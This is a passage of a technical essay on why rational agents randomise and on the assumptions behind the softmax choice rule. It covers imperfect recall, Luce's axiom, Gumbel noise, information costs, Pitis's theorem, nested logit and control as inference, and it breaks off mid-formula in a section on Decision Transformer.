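The robot, the driver and the rock-paper-scissors player all maximise expected utility over policies, and the best policy available to them is random. They give up none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A natural objection is that randomising only makes up for a handicap, and that an agent without the handicap would have no reason to randomise.

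| Problem | Best fixed policy | Random policy | With a little memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, equally likely to start in either cell | Never arrives from one side | 2 moves | 1.5 moves |
| Singh and colleagues' two states (R = 1, discount 0.9) | At best −8 | 0 | At least 8 |
| Absent-minded driver | 1 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, opponent knows the policy | −1 | 0 | No help |

The objection succeeds for the robot and the driver. A robot that remembers its last move can alternate between left and right and reach the goal in at most two moves. In Singh and colleagues' problem, alternating loses R at most once and then gains R at every step. The driver could mark the dashboard at the first exit and get home every time.

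An agent that forgets everything except how many steps it has taken never faces the same choice twice, so by Isbell's result some fixed policy is at least as good as any random one. Singh and colleagues concede that the only reason to rule out policies that depend on the step count is to save computation. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites a proof that fixed policies using a finite stretch of history can get arbitrarily close to optimal. It also cites experiments that cast doubt on whether random memoryless policies generally beat fixed ones.

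Sometimes, though, nobody can supply the memory, or nobody wants to. Tewolde and colleagues mention teams whose members can't communicate, and medical programs that must delete what they learn about unsuitable blood donors. They also mention safety tests in simulation, which work only if the AI system can't tell whether it has been through one before. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) has an everyday case. A company wants to find out which content people like, and its program runs on many phones that don't share information. With a fixed policy, every user would see the same content and the company would learn very little, so each phone should choose at random. (If the phones had serial numbers, odd ones could show one thing and even ones another. What the program needs is some way to make the phones differ, and a coin is the cheapest.)

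Whether a player benefits from randomising against an opponent depends on how well the opponent can predict the player's moves. If the opponent can't predict them at all, the player should play the best reply to the opponent's habits, such as paper every time against someone who plays rock too often. But if the opponent has a copy of the player's program, a longer memory or a cleverer fixed rule doesn't help, because the opponent can run the program too. The player then needs something the opponent can't see. A secret list of moves would work, but from the opponent's point of view it is a random policy.

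### Tossing a coin to be fair

Some people seem to value a coin toss even when they have a perfect memory and no opponent. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that if individuals and society both obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967. Suppose an official has one indivisible item to give to Ann or Bob, and both outcomes are equally good for society. By Harsanyi's rule, tossing a coin is as good as giving the item to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

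Diamond's view rejects Independence for society's preferences, though individuals' preferences can still satisfy it. One rule that fits his view multiplies the two people's chances of getting the good. If the official picks someone directly, the product is 0. If Ann wins with probability p, it is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 1/4, when the coin is fair. But once the coin lands in Ann's favour, Bob's chance is 0, so the rule recommends another toss. To stop at one toss, the official needs what McClennen calls resolute choice, which means sticking to the plan made before the toss.

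Harsanyi answered that policymakers must meet the same standards of rational choice as anyone else. One can also defend Independence by describing the outcomes more fully. "Ann gets it after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ann gets it because the official chose her", and an official who prefers the first can toss the coin and still maximise expected utility. This defence is consistent, but the more finely we describe outcomes, the fewer choices Independence can rule out.

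### Hedging when the odds are unknown

An urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. You name a colour, someone draws a ball, and you win £100 if the ball is that colour. If a share r of the balls is red, naming red wins with probability r and naming black wins with probability 1 − r. If you toss a fair coin to choose the colour, you win with probability ½r + ½(1 − r) = ½, whatever r is.

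Someone who thinks every proportion equally likely values all three options at £50, but someone who ranks options by their worst case values either colour at £0 and the coin at £50. The second person violates Independence by ranking red and black equally but preferring a mix of them to either. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 theory of such caution keeps Independence only when the option mixed in is a sure thing.

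The arithmetic is the same as in rock-paper-scissors, but the justification is weaker because the urn's contents, unlike an opponent's moves, weren't chosen in response to your policy. The coin also protects you only before the flip, because once it lands on red, the worst case is £0 again.

Engineers use the worst-case rule when they have several models of an environment and no probabilities for them. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, score each policy by its worst result, as if an adversary chose the environment. They consider, among others, policies that use only the time and the latest observation. Such policies don't need to randomise in a single known environment, because they can use the time, but the best one for several environments may have to. Deciding whether such a policy can reach a given score then becomes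 as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution.

### People who pay for a coin toss

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2017) reports the best-known test of whether people randomise on purpose. In each question, participants chose between two lotteries, and the experimenters paid them for one round picked at random. In one part, each question came up three times, far apart and without warning. In another, each question came up three times in a row, and participants knew this in advance. For some questions, they could also pay a small fee to have a computer toss a coin to decide.

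When the repetitions came in a row, 71% of participants varied their answers, as mentioned earlier. When the repetitions were far apart, 90% did. Some participants (29%) paid for the coin at least once. Nearly all of this behaviour occurred on "hard" questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. Of those who varied their answers when the repetitions were in a row, 79% said in a questionnaire that they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. With stakes ten times higher, half the participants still varied their answers to the one question they faced.

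Because only one round counts, answering X, X and Y works like a lottery that gives X two times in three. By the averaging argument, an expected-utility maximiser would gain nothing from this. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most people randomise on purpose, since tastes should not change between a question and its immediate repeat. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and that a model in which tastes do change that fast would fit their data. That explanation is harder to dismiss after Adeney's later experiment, in which most mixed answers were consistent with wavering preferences. Paying for a coin flip is better evidence that people want to randomise, but fewer than a third of participants did so, and some of them may have been paying to avoid the decision.

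*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that randomises deliberately. The agent has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries over money. Given a menu, it considers every mix of the options and picks the one whose final chances of each prize it likes best. It randomises only to get a lottery that was not on the menu, not because it values randomness for itself.

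For example, suppose someone has a cautious and a bold way of valuing money, and scores a lottery by multiplying its two expected utilities. A safe option has an expected utility of 4 on the cautious valuation and 1 on the bold one, and a risky option has 1 and 4, so each scores 4. A fair coin flip between them has an expected utility of 2.5 on both valuations, so it scores 6.25. This person's preferences violate Independence and the weaker condition of betweenness.

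The model can also violate Regularity, the condition that removing an option never makes another option less likely, and we can observe this in choices. Suppose we add a third option with expected utilities of 2.45 and 2.45, which scores about 6. The person ignores it and keeps mixing the safe and risky options evenly. If we then remove the risky option, the best mix of what remains uses the safe option only about 5% of the time, down from 50%, because the risky option is no longer there to hedge it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that their model always violates Regularity somewhere, unless the agent randomises only between options it finds equally good. The softmax rule never violates it, since removing an action raises the probability of all the others.

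An agent that does value randomness for itself needs a different model. In *Merton's Problem with Recursive Perturbed Utility*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2026) study an investor who values the entropy of her own choices as well as her final wealth. Her preferences violate Independence for her own coin tosses. Adding the satisfaction from each fails if she is not risk-averse enough, because she can then raise the total without limit by making her choices ever more random. Dai and colleagues prevent this by giving further randomising less weight the more she has already done. She then draws the share of her wealth to put in stocks from a bell curve, which is narrower when she is more risk-averse or the market is more volatile. When her taste for randomness is weak, the wealth she loses by indulging it is smaller still.

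## Which assumptions lead to the softmax rule?

The investor in Merton's problem randomises because her objective rewards entropy. The softmax rule likewise follows from the entropy bonus described earlier. This justification is weak, because an agent could value some other measure of spread, or none. Researchers have also derived the rule without assuming the bonus, starting from a condition on the odds of choosing one action over another, from noise in a maximiser's values, or from a penalty on information. Pitis derives both the rule and the bonus from axioms about choice.

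### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. A diner who picks fish twice as often as steak from a two-dish menu should still do so when the menu also has soup.

*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) states the theorem that Luce drew from this. Suppose that, given any two options, an agent sometimes picks each of them. Then its odds of picking one option over another are independent of the menu if and only if every option a has a number α(a) such that the agent picks a with probability exp(α(a)) divided by the sum of exp(α(b)) over every option b on the menu. To find α, we choose one option as a reference and let every other option's weight be its odds against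 the reference. Because the odds never change, the same weights work for every menu, and α is the logarithm of the weight.

Softmax at β = 1 picks A over B with odds of 2.72 to 1 whether or not C is available. Under many other random rules, the odds between two actions change with the other actions available. An agent that draws two of the three actions at random and takes the better one picks A twice as often as B, but always picks A over B when C is unavailable. The ε-greedy rule, common in machine learning, usually takes the best action and otherwise picks uniformly at random. If it picks uniformly 30% of the time and only B and C are available, it picks B 85% of the time and C 15%. When A is also available, it picks B and C 10% of the time each, so the odds of B over C fall from nearly 6 to 1 to even.

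Luce later called his axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality", but it doesn't require better options to have higher weights α, so an agent that reliably favours the worst actions can satisfy it. It also doesn't require an agent to randomise between better and worse options. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues drop the requirement that every option has some chance of being chosen, and show that the axiom then describes any agent that chooses only among the best options by some ranking and breaks ties with Luce's weights. A maximiser that breaks ties by tossing a coin is one such agent. The paper calls the dropped requirement "unduly restrictive", since it may permit an agent to choose dominated actions.

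*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) connects the weights to utility by studying how choices change with deliberation time. It gives axioms under which an agent follows the softmax rule at every deliberation time. Each option has a fixed utility and a fixed bias, and only the noise level depends on the time. If the noise vanishes, utility decides the choice, and the biases matter only when options tie for the highest utility.

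### A maximiser with noisy values

Luce treated choice as inherently random. The economist Daniel McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) developed this approach for choices such as whether to travel by car or bus. In this model, every traveller takes the option with the highest utility. Part of that utility is common to everyone with the same observed attributes, such as age and income, and the rest varies from person to person. McFadden explains in ACCESS Magazine that the costs of the alternatives determine the point in the distribution of tastes where people switch from one to another.

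The choice probabilities depend on how the noise is distributed. They follow the softmax rule exactly if each option's noise is independent and has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its standard deviation is about 1.28/β, so a high β means little noise.

We can picture each action as an alarm that goes off at a random time, with the first alarm determining which action is chosen. For each action, let T = exp(−β × noisy value), so that the action with the highest noisy value has the smallest T. With Gumbel noise, T for action a has the same distribution as the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random at a constant rate of exp(β × value of a). The chance that a given alarm goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the softmax rule. In the three-action example at β = 1, A's alarm goes off first 73.1% of the time.

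An observer who sees only the choices can't tell a sampler from a maximiser whose values carry Gumbel noise. How well the maximiser does depends on what the noise represents. If we shift the noise to average zero, the winning action's noisy value averages (1/β) log Σ exp(β × value), which is 10.31 in the example. If the noise reflects real changes in taste or circumstances, the agent gets 10.31 on average, compared with 10 from always taking A. If the noise is misperception, the agent gets 9.73 on average and overestimates the value of its choices by 0.58, which equals the entropy of its policy.

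Pitis cites a 1977 proof by John Yellott that, with at least three options and independent noise of the same shape added to each, only Gumbel noise satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. For an agent that picks the option with the highest noisy value, assuming Gumbel noise therefore amounts to assuming Luce's axiom, so the noise derivation isn't separate support for the softmax rule. Planning may give an independent reason to assume Gumbel noise, because an agent that plans ahead takes maxima repeatedly, and the maximum of many noisy estimates tends towards a Gumbel shape under suitable conditions. Pitis notes that an exact version of this argument would have to show how the noise carries over from one step to the next.

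### A cost on information

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, penalise an agent for deliberating. They motivate this with the example of an antelope fleeing a predator, which would probably be eaten before it finished considering every escape route. Their agent starts with a reference policy, which is what it would do without thinking, and is penalised for moving away from it.

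The derivation uses three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost depends only on the probability of the possibilities that remain, rises as that probability falls, and is the same whether the narrowing takes one step or two. Halving the probability twice leaves 1/4, so the cost of reaching 1/4 must be twice the cost of reaching 1/2. Only a logarithm turns multiplied probabilities into added costs, so the cost is −(1/β) log p, where p is the remaining probability and β is a positive constant. Similarly, in physics, squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p.

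Averaged over the agent's choices, this deliberation penalty is 1/β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. This is the KL penalty described earlier, so the best policy is the softmax rule if the reference policy is uniform. In the three-action example at β = 1, the agent averages 9.73, and subtracting the penalty of 0.52 leaves 9.21. An agent with the entropy bonus makes the same choices but scores them at 10.31. The gap between the two scores is log 3, which doesn't matter while the menu stays the same but does when it grows.

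Grau-Moya and Braun (2015), in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, describe a procedure that would produce these choices. The agent draws a candidate action from its reference policy and accepts it with probability exp(β × (value − T)), where T is at least as high as the best action's value. If it rejects the candidate, it draws again. With a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and T = 10, it always accepts A, accepts B 37% of the time and almost never accepts C. It needs 2.2 draws on average, and its choices follow the softmax rule. In general, the average number of draws is at least the exponential of the KL divergence, so this divergence does measure a kind of effort. But to set T, the agent needs to know in advance roughly how good the best action is.

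The information cost can justify softmax only for an agent that doesn't yet know the values of its actions. Once an agent knows that action A is worth 10 and B is worth 9, it has nothing left to work out and should take A.

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) studies an agent that is uncertain about the payoffs of its actions and can ask any questions about them. Asking lowers its payoff by 1/β for each unit by which it expects the answers to reduce the entropy of its beliefs. This deduction is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions. After getting the answers, the agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

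The earlier traveller knows that one of two routes is better by 1 unit but has no idea which. At β = 1, finding out for certain subtracts 0.69 units and adds only 0.5 over a guess. The traveller does best with a hint that is right 73.1% of the time, which subtracts 0.11 and adds 0.23. The softmax rule gives the same probability for two options that differ by 1. Matějka and McKay prove that the best choice of information always leads to the softmax rule when the actions look alike beforehand. If they don't, the formula includes a reference policy, which is how often the agent takes each action on average.

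This agent maximises expected utility throughout. Its choices look random only to someone who knows the payoffs but not the answers the agent received. Matějka and McKay acknowledge that the result depends on the entropy-based cost of information. Other cost functions can give other rules.

### Pitis's theorem

Pitis sets out to say how an artificial agent should choose. The obstacle is Independence, which makes a random choice worth the average of its parts. By that standard the softmax policy is worth 9.73 in the three-action example, but an agent with the entropy bonus values it at 10.31. Pitis's theorem, from July 2026, avoids the conflict by applying Independence to chance, meaning what the world does, and setting different conditions for choice, meaning what the agent does. The axioms are:

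- *Expected utility for chance*: the agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for lotteries over fixed plans, where the world supplies all the randomness.
- *Dynamic consistency*: the agent ranks two plans that start with the same action in the same way as it ranks what follows that action.
- *Policy IIA* (for "independence of irrelevant alternatives"): the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values.
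- *Value IIA*: an action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- *Monotonicity*: a better action always has a higher probability, and improving an action never makes the menu worse.

The theorem covers finite Markov decision processes with at least three actions. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) the value of having a choice of actions in state s. The axioms for chance give Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)], where R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, which is less than 1, and E is the average over possible next states s′. The axioms give this equation only for fixed plans, and Pitis assumes that it also holds when the agent will randomise later.

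The odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. By Policy IIA, each of these odds depends only on a difference in value, so the odds for a difference of 10 must be the product of the odds for differences of 1 and 9. An increasing function that turns sums into products must be exponential. The odds are therefore exp(β × difference) for some positive β, which is the softmax rule.

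The next step finds the value of a menu. By Value IIA, removing an action with probability p costs the menu some amount f(p). With two actions worth q₁ and q₂, the menu is worth q₁ + f(π₂), because removing action 2 leaves action 1. It is also worth q₂ + f(π₁). So f(π₁) − f(π₂) equals q₁ − q₂, which is (1/β) log(π₁/π₂) under the softmax rule. With three actions, adding action 2 and then action 3 to a menu must give the same total as adding them in the opposite order, which gives a second equation. Both equations hold if

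f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p).

To show that this formula is the only solution, Pitis considers the difference h(p) between it and any other solution. The equations make h symmetric around ½ and zero at p = 0. They also imply that if h has a positive maximum at some p, it reaches the same height at p(1 − p). Repeating this step gives probabilities ever closer to zero at which h is equally high. But h has to approach zero as p does, so it can't have a positive maximum. A negative minimum is impossible for the same reason, so h is zero everywhere.

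For the three-action example at β = 1, the formula gives these losses:

| Action removed | Its probability | Value lost | Value of the remaining menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10) | 0.731 | 1.313 | 9.000 |
| B (9) | 0.269 | 0.313 | 10.000 |
| C (0) | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 10.313 |

We can build any menu by starting with one action and adding the others. The logarithms cancel in the sum, so the menu's value is q − (1/β) log π for any action on it. In the example, A gives 10 + 0.313 and B gives 9 + 1.313, which both equal 10.313. With softmax probabilities, this is the "log-sum-exp" value, (1/β) log Σ exp(βq). Averaging q − (1/β) log π over the policy gives the average value of the actions plus 1/β times the entropy, so the entropy bonus follows from the proof without being assumed.

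Substituting the log-sum-exp value into the formula for Q gives the *soft Bellman equation*:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β × (R(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)])).

The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes a maximiser, uses the maximum over actions where the soft equation uses the log-sum-exp. The two agree as β goes to infinity. The soft equation has exactly one solution for each β. The economist John Rust derived it from Gumbel noise in a 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. Conditioning an agent's actions on success also leads to the soft equation.

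### What is being able to choose worth?

Pitis interprets the entropy bonus as the value of being able to choose. An agent that picks A 73% of the time faces the same outcome probabilities as one that has A imposed on it 73% of the time, but it could still change its policy, for instance if it learned something new. It seems reasonable that the agent that can choose should be at least as well off.

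It is less clear that the advantage should equal the entropy. At β = 0.1, an agent that can take only A or B averages 9.52 and values its menu at 16.44. Adding C, which is worth 0, lowers its average to 7.98, but a larger entropy bonus raises the menu's value to 18.21. This measure also assigns value to a choice between actions with identical effects. At β = 1, an agent whose only action is worth 10 gains 0.69 when it gets an exact copy of that action.

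The bonus makes more sense if each action has a hidden component of value that the agent discovers just before choosing. If those components are independent and Gumbel-distributed, the entropy equals the average value the agent gains by responding to them. An exact copy of an action would have the same hidden component as the original, so it would add nothing. But Pitis's theorem doesn't assume hidden components, and Pitis says the axioms "do not explain why choice itself is valuable".

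Much of the argument depends on Value IIA, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. An agent that values a menu at the average value of its actions violates it. When several actions are equally good, removing one doesn't change the menu's value for such an agent, yet the action's probability is 1/2 on a menu of two and 1/3 on a menu of three. The agent with a penalty for deliberating away from a uniform reference policy also violates Value IIA, although it makes the same choices from any single menu as the agent with the bonus.

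Pitis gives two replacements for Value IIA. The first assumes that a small improvement in an action raises the menu's value in proportion to that action's probability. The second assumes that the agent maximises average value minus a cost that adds up over the actions' probabilities. Given the other assumptions, each is equivalent to Value IIA together with the monotonicity condition on value, so neither adds evidence for Value IIA.

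Monotonicity rules out maximisers from the start. A maximiser that can take A gives both B and C zero probability, although B is better than C. So the theorem shows which rule to use if the agent must favour better actions without excluding worse ones, and if the value of a menu must be tied to the choice probabilities. It doesn't show that maximising is irrational. Pitis treats the choice between the ordinary and soft Bellman equations as a design decision about whether the agent should value its own ability to choose.

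That decision can change what the agent does over a series of choices. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single action worth 10, and another leads to a room with ten identical actions worth 9 each, with no discounting. A maximiser takes the first door. An agent using the soft Bellman equation at β = 1 values the second room at 9 + log 10 = 11.30, so it takes the second door 79% of the time. An agent penalised for deliberation, measured as departure from a uniform reference policy in each room, values the rooms at 10 and 9, so it takes the first door 73% of the time.

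### How much return does softmax give up?

Raising β never lowers a softmax agent's real return, which excludes the entropy bonus. To prove this, Pitis compares the policies at two values of β. Each policy maximises return plus 1/β times entropy at its own β. The lower β gives more weight to entropy, so its policy must have at least as much entropy as the other. If that policy also had a higher return, it would beat the other at the higher β, which contradicts the other being the best there.

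The most that a softmax agent can lose compared with the best policy is

log|A| / (β(1 − γ)),

where |A| is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. With three actions and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 11 at β = 1 and 0.11 at β = 100. The real loss is often much smaller. For the single choice between A, B and C at β = 1, where γ is 0, the limit is 1.10 and the loss is 0.27.

The results can be worse if some actions make the future count for more, as an investment might. Pitis gives the example of a safe action with a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a risky one with a reward of −25 and a factor of 2. A maximiser always takes the safe action and gets 20 in total. A softmax agent sometimes takes the risky action, and when β is below about 0.38 its soft Bellman equation has no finite solution. Pitis rules out such cases with a further axiom, which requires that rewards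 far enough in the future stop mattering under every policy.

These results give no reason to prefer a finite β, because raising β can only increase the real return of an agent that knows its Q-values. Uncertainty, hidden states and opponents can be reasons to randomise, but Pitis points out that they don't determine the softmax form or the size of β.

### No axiom fixes β

The theorem shows that some β exists but doesn't determine its value, and we can infer only the product of β and the reward scale from an agent's choices. Engineers who train language models on human feedback set both the reward scale and the strength of the KL penalty that keeps the model near its reference policy. As Pitis notes, they therefore need to tune only one of the two, because changing the reward scale has the same effect as changing the penalty.

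The other derivations give β a meaning outside the axioms. If a maximiser's values carry Gumbel noise, the spread of the noise determines β. If an agent gives up utility to get information, 1/β is the utility it gives up per unit. This second account makes the testable prediction that when the stakes rise tenfold and 1/β stays the same, the agent should investigate more and make fewer mistakes.

In *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences* (Ilut and Valchev, 2024), β depends on how much the agent still has to learn. The agent must keep the entropy of its choices above a floor proportional to its uncertainty about the values. As the agent learns, its uncertainty generally shrinks and it chooses more like a maximiser. This explains why β should change over time, but the modeller still has to choose how much entropy to require for a given amount of uncertainty.

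### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom comes from the economist Gérard Debreu, who reviewed Luce's book in 1960. In the usual version, a traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Under the axiom, the odds between the train and the red bus must stay even, and the two buses are equally good, so the traveller takes each of the three options a third of the time. The axiom therefore predicts that the traveller will take the train less often, although the blue bus gives them no reason to.

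Pitis gives a version for language models, in which a model has 11 candidate answers of equal value. Ten are paraphrases of one another and one has a different meaning. The softmax rule gives each answer a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases together get 91% and the different answer gets 9%. Raising β doesn't change these probabilities, because the values are equal.

The problem can also affect training. Pitis cites Xu and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a reward model trained under the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives can misrank answers when one kind of answer has many near-duplicates.

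One repair is McFadden's *nested logit* model of 1978, which sorts similar actions into groups called nests. The agent first chooses a nest, using the softmax rule with inverse temperature μ on the nests' log-sum-exp values. It then chooses an action within that nest, using softmax again with the nest's own inverse temperature, β. If μ equals every nest's β, this is the ordinary softmax rule. If μ is smaller, adding an action takes probability mainly from the others in its nest.

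For the 11 answers, the paraphrases' nest is worth log(10)/β more than the nest with the single answer. Its total probability is therefore 10^(μ/β) / (10^(μ/β) + 1):

| μ/β | Ten paraphrases | One different answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary softmax) | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 44% |
| Close to 0 | 50% | 50% |

The ten paraphrases count as a single answer only in the limit where the agent is far closer to a maximiser within nests than between them. Someone also has to decide which actions belong together, and many answers are neither paraphrases nor clearly different. A reference policy can also make the paraphrases count as one answer. If it gives the different answer a probability of one half and splits the other half among the paraphrases, the agent keeps those probabilities when all the answers have equal value. But the designer then has to choose the right reference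 policy.

Matějka and McKay avoid the problem by letting the agent's beliefs determine which options count as similar. Suppose a fast bus is worth 1, a slow bus 0, and the train ½, and each bus is equally likely to be fast or slow. If the traveller knows that the two buses always run at the same speed, she treats them as one option and takes the train half the time. If she knows that one is fast whenever the other is slow, she investigates only which bus is faster and never takes the train.

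Their agent can also have a good reason to change the odds between old options when a new one is added. Suppose action 1 yields 0 in one state of the world and 1 in another, while action 2 always yields ½. If the first state is likely enough, the agent takes action 2 without investigating. Adding a third action with a large gain in the first state and an equally large loss in the second makes it worthwhile to find out the state. If the agent then gets evidence for the second state, it may take action 1, which it never took before. This violates Regularity, which the softmax rule always satisfies.

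## Can an agent choose well by conditioning on success?

The softmax rule can also be derived from probability theory. An agent can suppose that it has already succeeded, work out how likely it is to have taken each action, and sample an action from those probabilities instead of looking for the best one. Researchers call this *control as inference* because it treats choosing an action (control) as working out something unknown from evidence (inference).

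*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) credits Emanuel Todorov with showing in 2006 that inference can solve a class of control problems. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) names a tutorial by Sergey Levine as a key reference for the field.

### Treating success as evidence

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds a yes-or-no variable for success to a model of the world. The probability of success is proportional to exp(β × reward). Since a probability can't exceed 1, we can subtract the highest reward from every reward, which doesn't change the result of conditioning on success.

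If p(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s before we know about success, Bayes' rule gives

p(a | s, success) = p(a | s) × exp(β × r(s, a)) / Σ_b p(b | s) × exp(β × r(s, b)).

If every action is equally likely beforehand, p(a | s) cancels and the result is the softmax rule. Grau-Moya and Braun's procedure of drawing and rejecting candidates is one way to do the conditioning, with "accepted" in place of "success".

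The derivation is short because it starts by assuming the exponential. Levine concedes that this may seem a "peculiar and arbitrary choice". If the probability of success were proportional to the reward, the agent would choose actions worth 10, 9 and 0 with probabilities of 10/19, 9/19 and 0. The exponential is convenient because rewards add over a run while the probabilities of succeeding at each step multiply, so the probability of succeeding at every step is proportional to exp(β × total reward).

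In a world without chance, the agent can plan by working backwards from the last step. For each action, it computes the probability that everything from then on succeeds. The logarithms of these probabilities, divided by β, are the values in the soft Bellman equation.

When a choice takes several steps, the result of conditioning on success depends on how likely the agent was to take each action beforehand. In the earlier example, one door leads to a single action worth 10 and the other to ten identical actions worth 9 each. If all 11 complete plans are equally likely beforehand, an agent conditioning at β = 1 usually picks the second door, as it would under the soft Bellman equation. If the two doors are equally likely beforehand, it usually picks the first. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) starts from equally likely actions in each state, so its formula averages the exponentials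 where the usual soft Bellman equation adds them, which makes ten copies of an action worth no more than one.

### When luck enters

Suppose a safe action always yields a utility of 1, and a gamble yields 3 or −3 with equal probability. The gamble's expected utility is 0, so a maximiser takes the safe action.

At β = 1, the safe action succeeds with probability e⁻² ≈ 0.135. The gamble succeeds with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.501. If both actions are equally likely beforehand, an agent that conditions on success picks the gamble 79% of the time. It averages 0.21, less than the 0.5 it would get by choosing by coin toss.

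When the gamble succeeds, it has almost always paid 3. Levine explains that the agent behaves as if it could influence chance but incurred a penalty for departing from the true odds. It values the gamble as if it could raise the chance of winning from 50% to 99.8%, for an average reward of 2.99. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two sets of odds, 0.68, which leaves 2.31, more than the 1 it would get from the safe action.

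*Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (Tolpin and Dobkin, 2021) gives an example in which the luck is another person's choice. Alice wants to avoid Bob, who goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time. If she always goes to the second bar, she avoids him 55% of the time. One published algorithm conditions each of her choices on a sample of Bob's choice, as if she knew where he was going. It sends her to the second bar only 55% of the time, and calculates that she always avoids him. But she doesn't know where he is going, so she would avoid him 50.5% of the time.

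*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) instead attributes failures like the gamble to a mismatch between what counts as success and what we want. In the example, the gamble is more likely to "succeed" because the exponential gives a reward of 3 far more weight than a reward of 1. An agent whose utility was exp(reward) would be right to prefer the gamble.

We can remove the mismatch by making the probability of success rise in a straight line, from 0 at a reward of −3 to 1 at a reward of 3. The safe action then succeeds two times in three and the gamble one time in two, so conditioning picks the safe action 57% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss. In general, conditioning raises the success rate by the variance of the actions' success probabilities divided by their average, so the gain is small when the choice of action makes little difference. The paper therefore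 describes conditioning on a well-chosen success as a conservative way to improve a policy.

If Alice wants to meet Bob and, like him, starts out choosing the first bar 55% of the time, conditioning on a meeting sends her there 60% of the time. She then meets him 51% of the time, compared with 55% if she always went there. Repeating the process helps. If the agent choosing between the safe action and the gamble uses each new policy as the next starting point, it picks the safe action about 95% of the time after ten rounds and approaches a maximiser as the rounds continue.

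### Holding the world's odds fixed

Levine keeps the exponential but lets inference change only the agent's actions. The agent should choose the policy whose runs in the real world are closest, in KL divergence, to the runs the agent would infer from success.

For a single choice, let p(o | a) be the probability that action a leads to outcome o. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, conditioning on success gives the pair (a, o) a probability proportional to p(o | a) × exp(β × r(o)). Following a policy π in the real world gives the same pair probability π(a) × p(o | a). In the divergence between these two distributions, p(o | a) cancels, leaving the average of log π(a) − β × r(o), plus a constant. Minimising this is the same as maximising average reward plus 1/β times the policy's entropy.

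The solution is the softmax rule applied to expected rewards, and over several steps it gives the soft Bellman equation. The safe action has an expected reward of 1 and the gamble has an expected reward of 0, so at β = 1 the agent picks the safe action 73% of the time.

The agent then no longer simply conditions on success. It imitates the conditioned distribution as closely as the real odds allow. Levine calls this departure from the original framework "a bit unsatisfying", but it is necessary. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* notes that an approximation that also adjusts the model of the world again tilts that model towards valuable outcomes.

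*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the problem differently, by inferring a whole fixed policy from its expected return. For a single choice, this gives the same probabilities as entropy regularisation, but the two differ when a state comes up repeatedly. For example, an agent might face the same choice ten times, with a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the other. At β = 1, an agent that redraws its action each time takes the better one 73% of the time. An agent that draws one policy and keeps it is choosing between totals of 10 and 0, so it has a 99.995% probability of taking the better action every time.

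### Asking for a high return

The luck problem reappeared in a popular method of training agents from records. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on records of past behaviour. Each record listed the state, the action and the total reward still to come at each step, and the network learned to predict the next action from these. An operator enters a high target for total reward, and the network outputs the kind of action that preceded such totals in the data. After each step, the program lowers the target by the reward just received.

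This was attractive because it replaced estimating values with ordinary prediction. Chen and colleagues reported that it matched or beat the best comparable methods on Atari games and other standard tasks. They compared the methods on offline learning, where the analyst has a fixed log of past behaviour and can't change how it was produced (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

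With unlimited data, such a network learns

p(a | s, return g) = b(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

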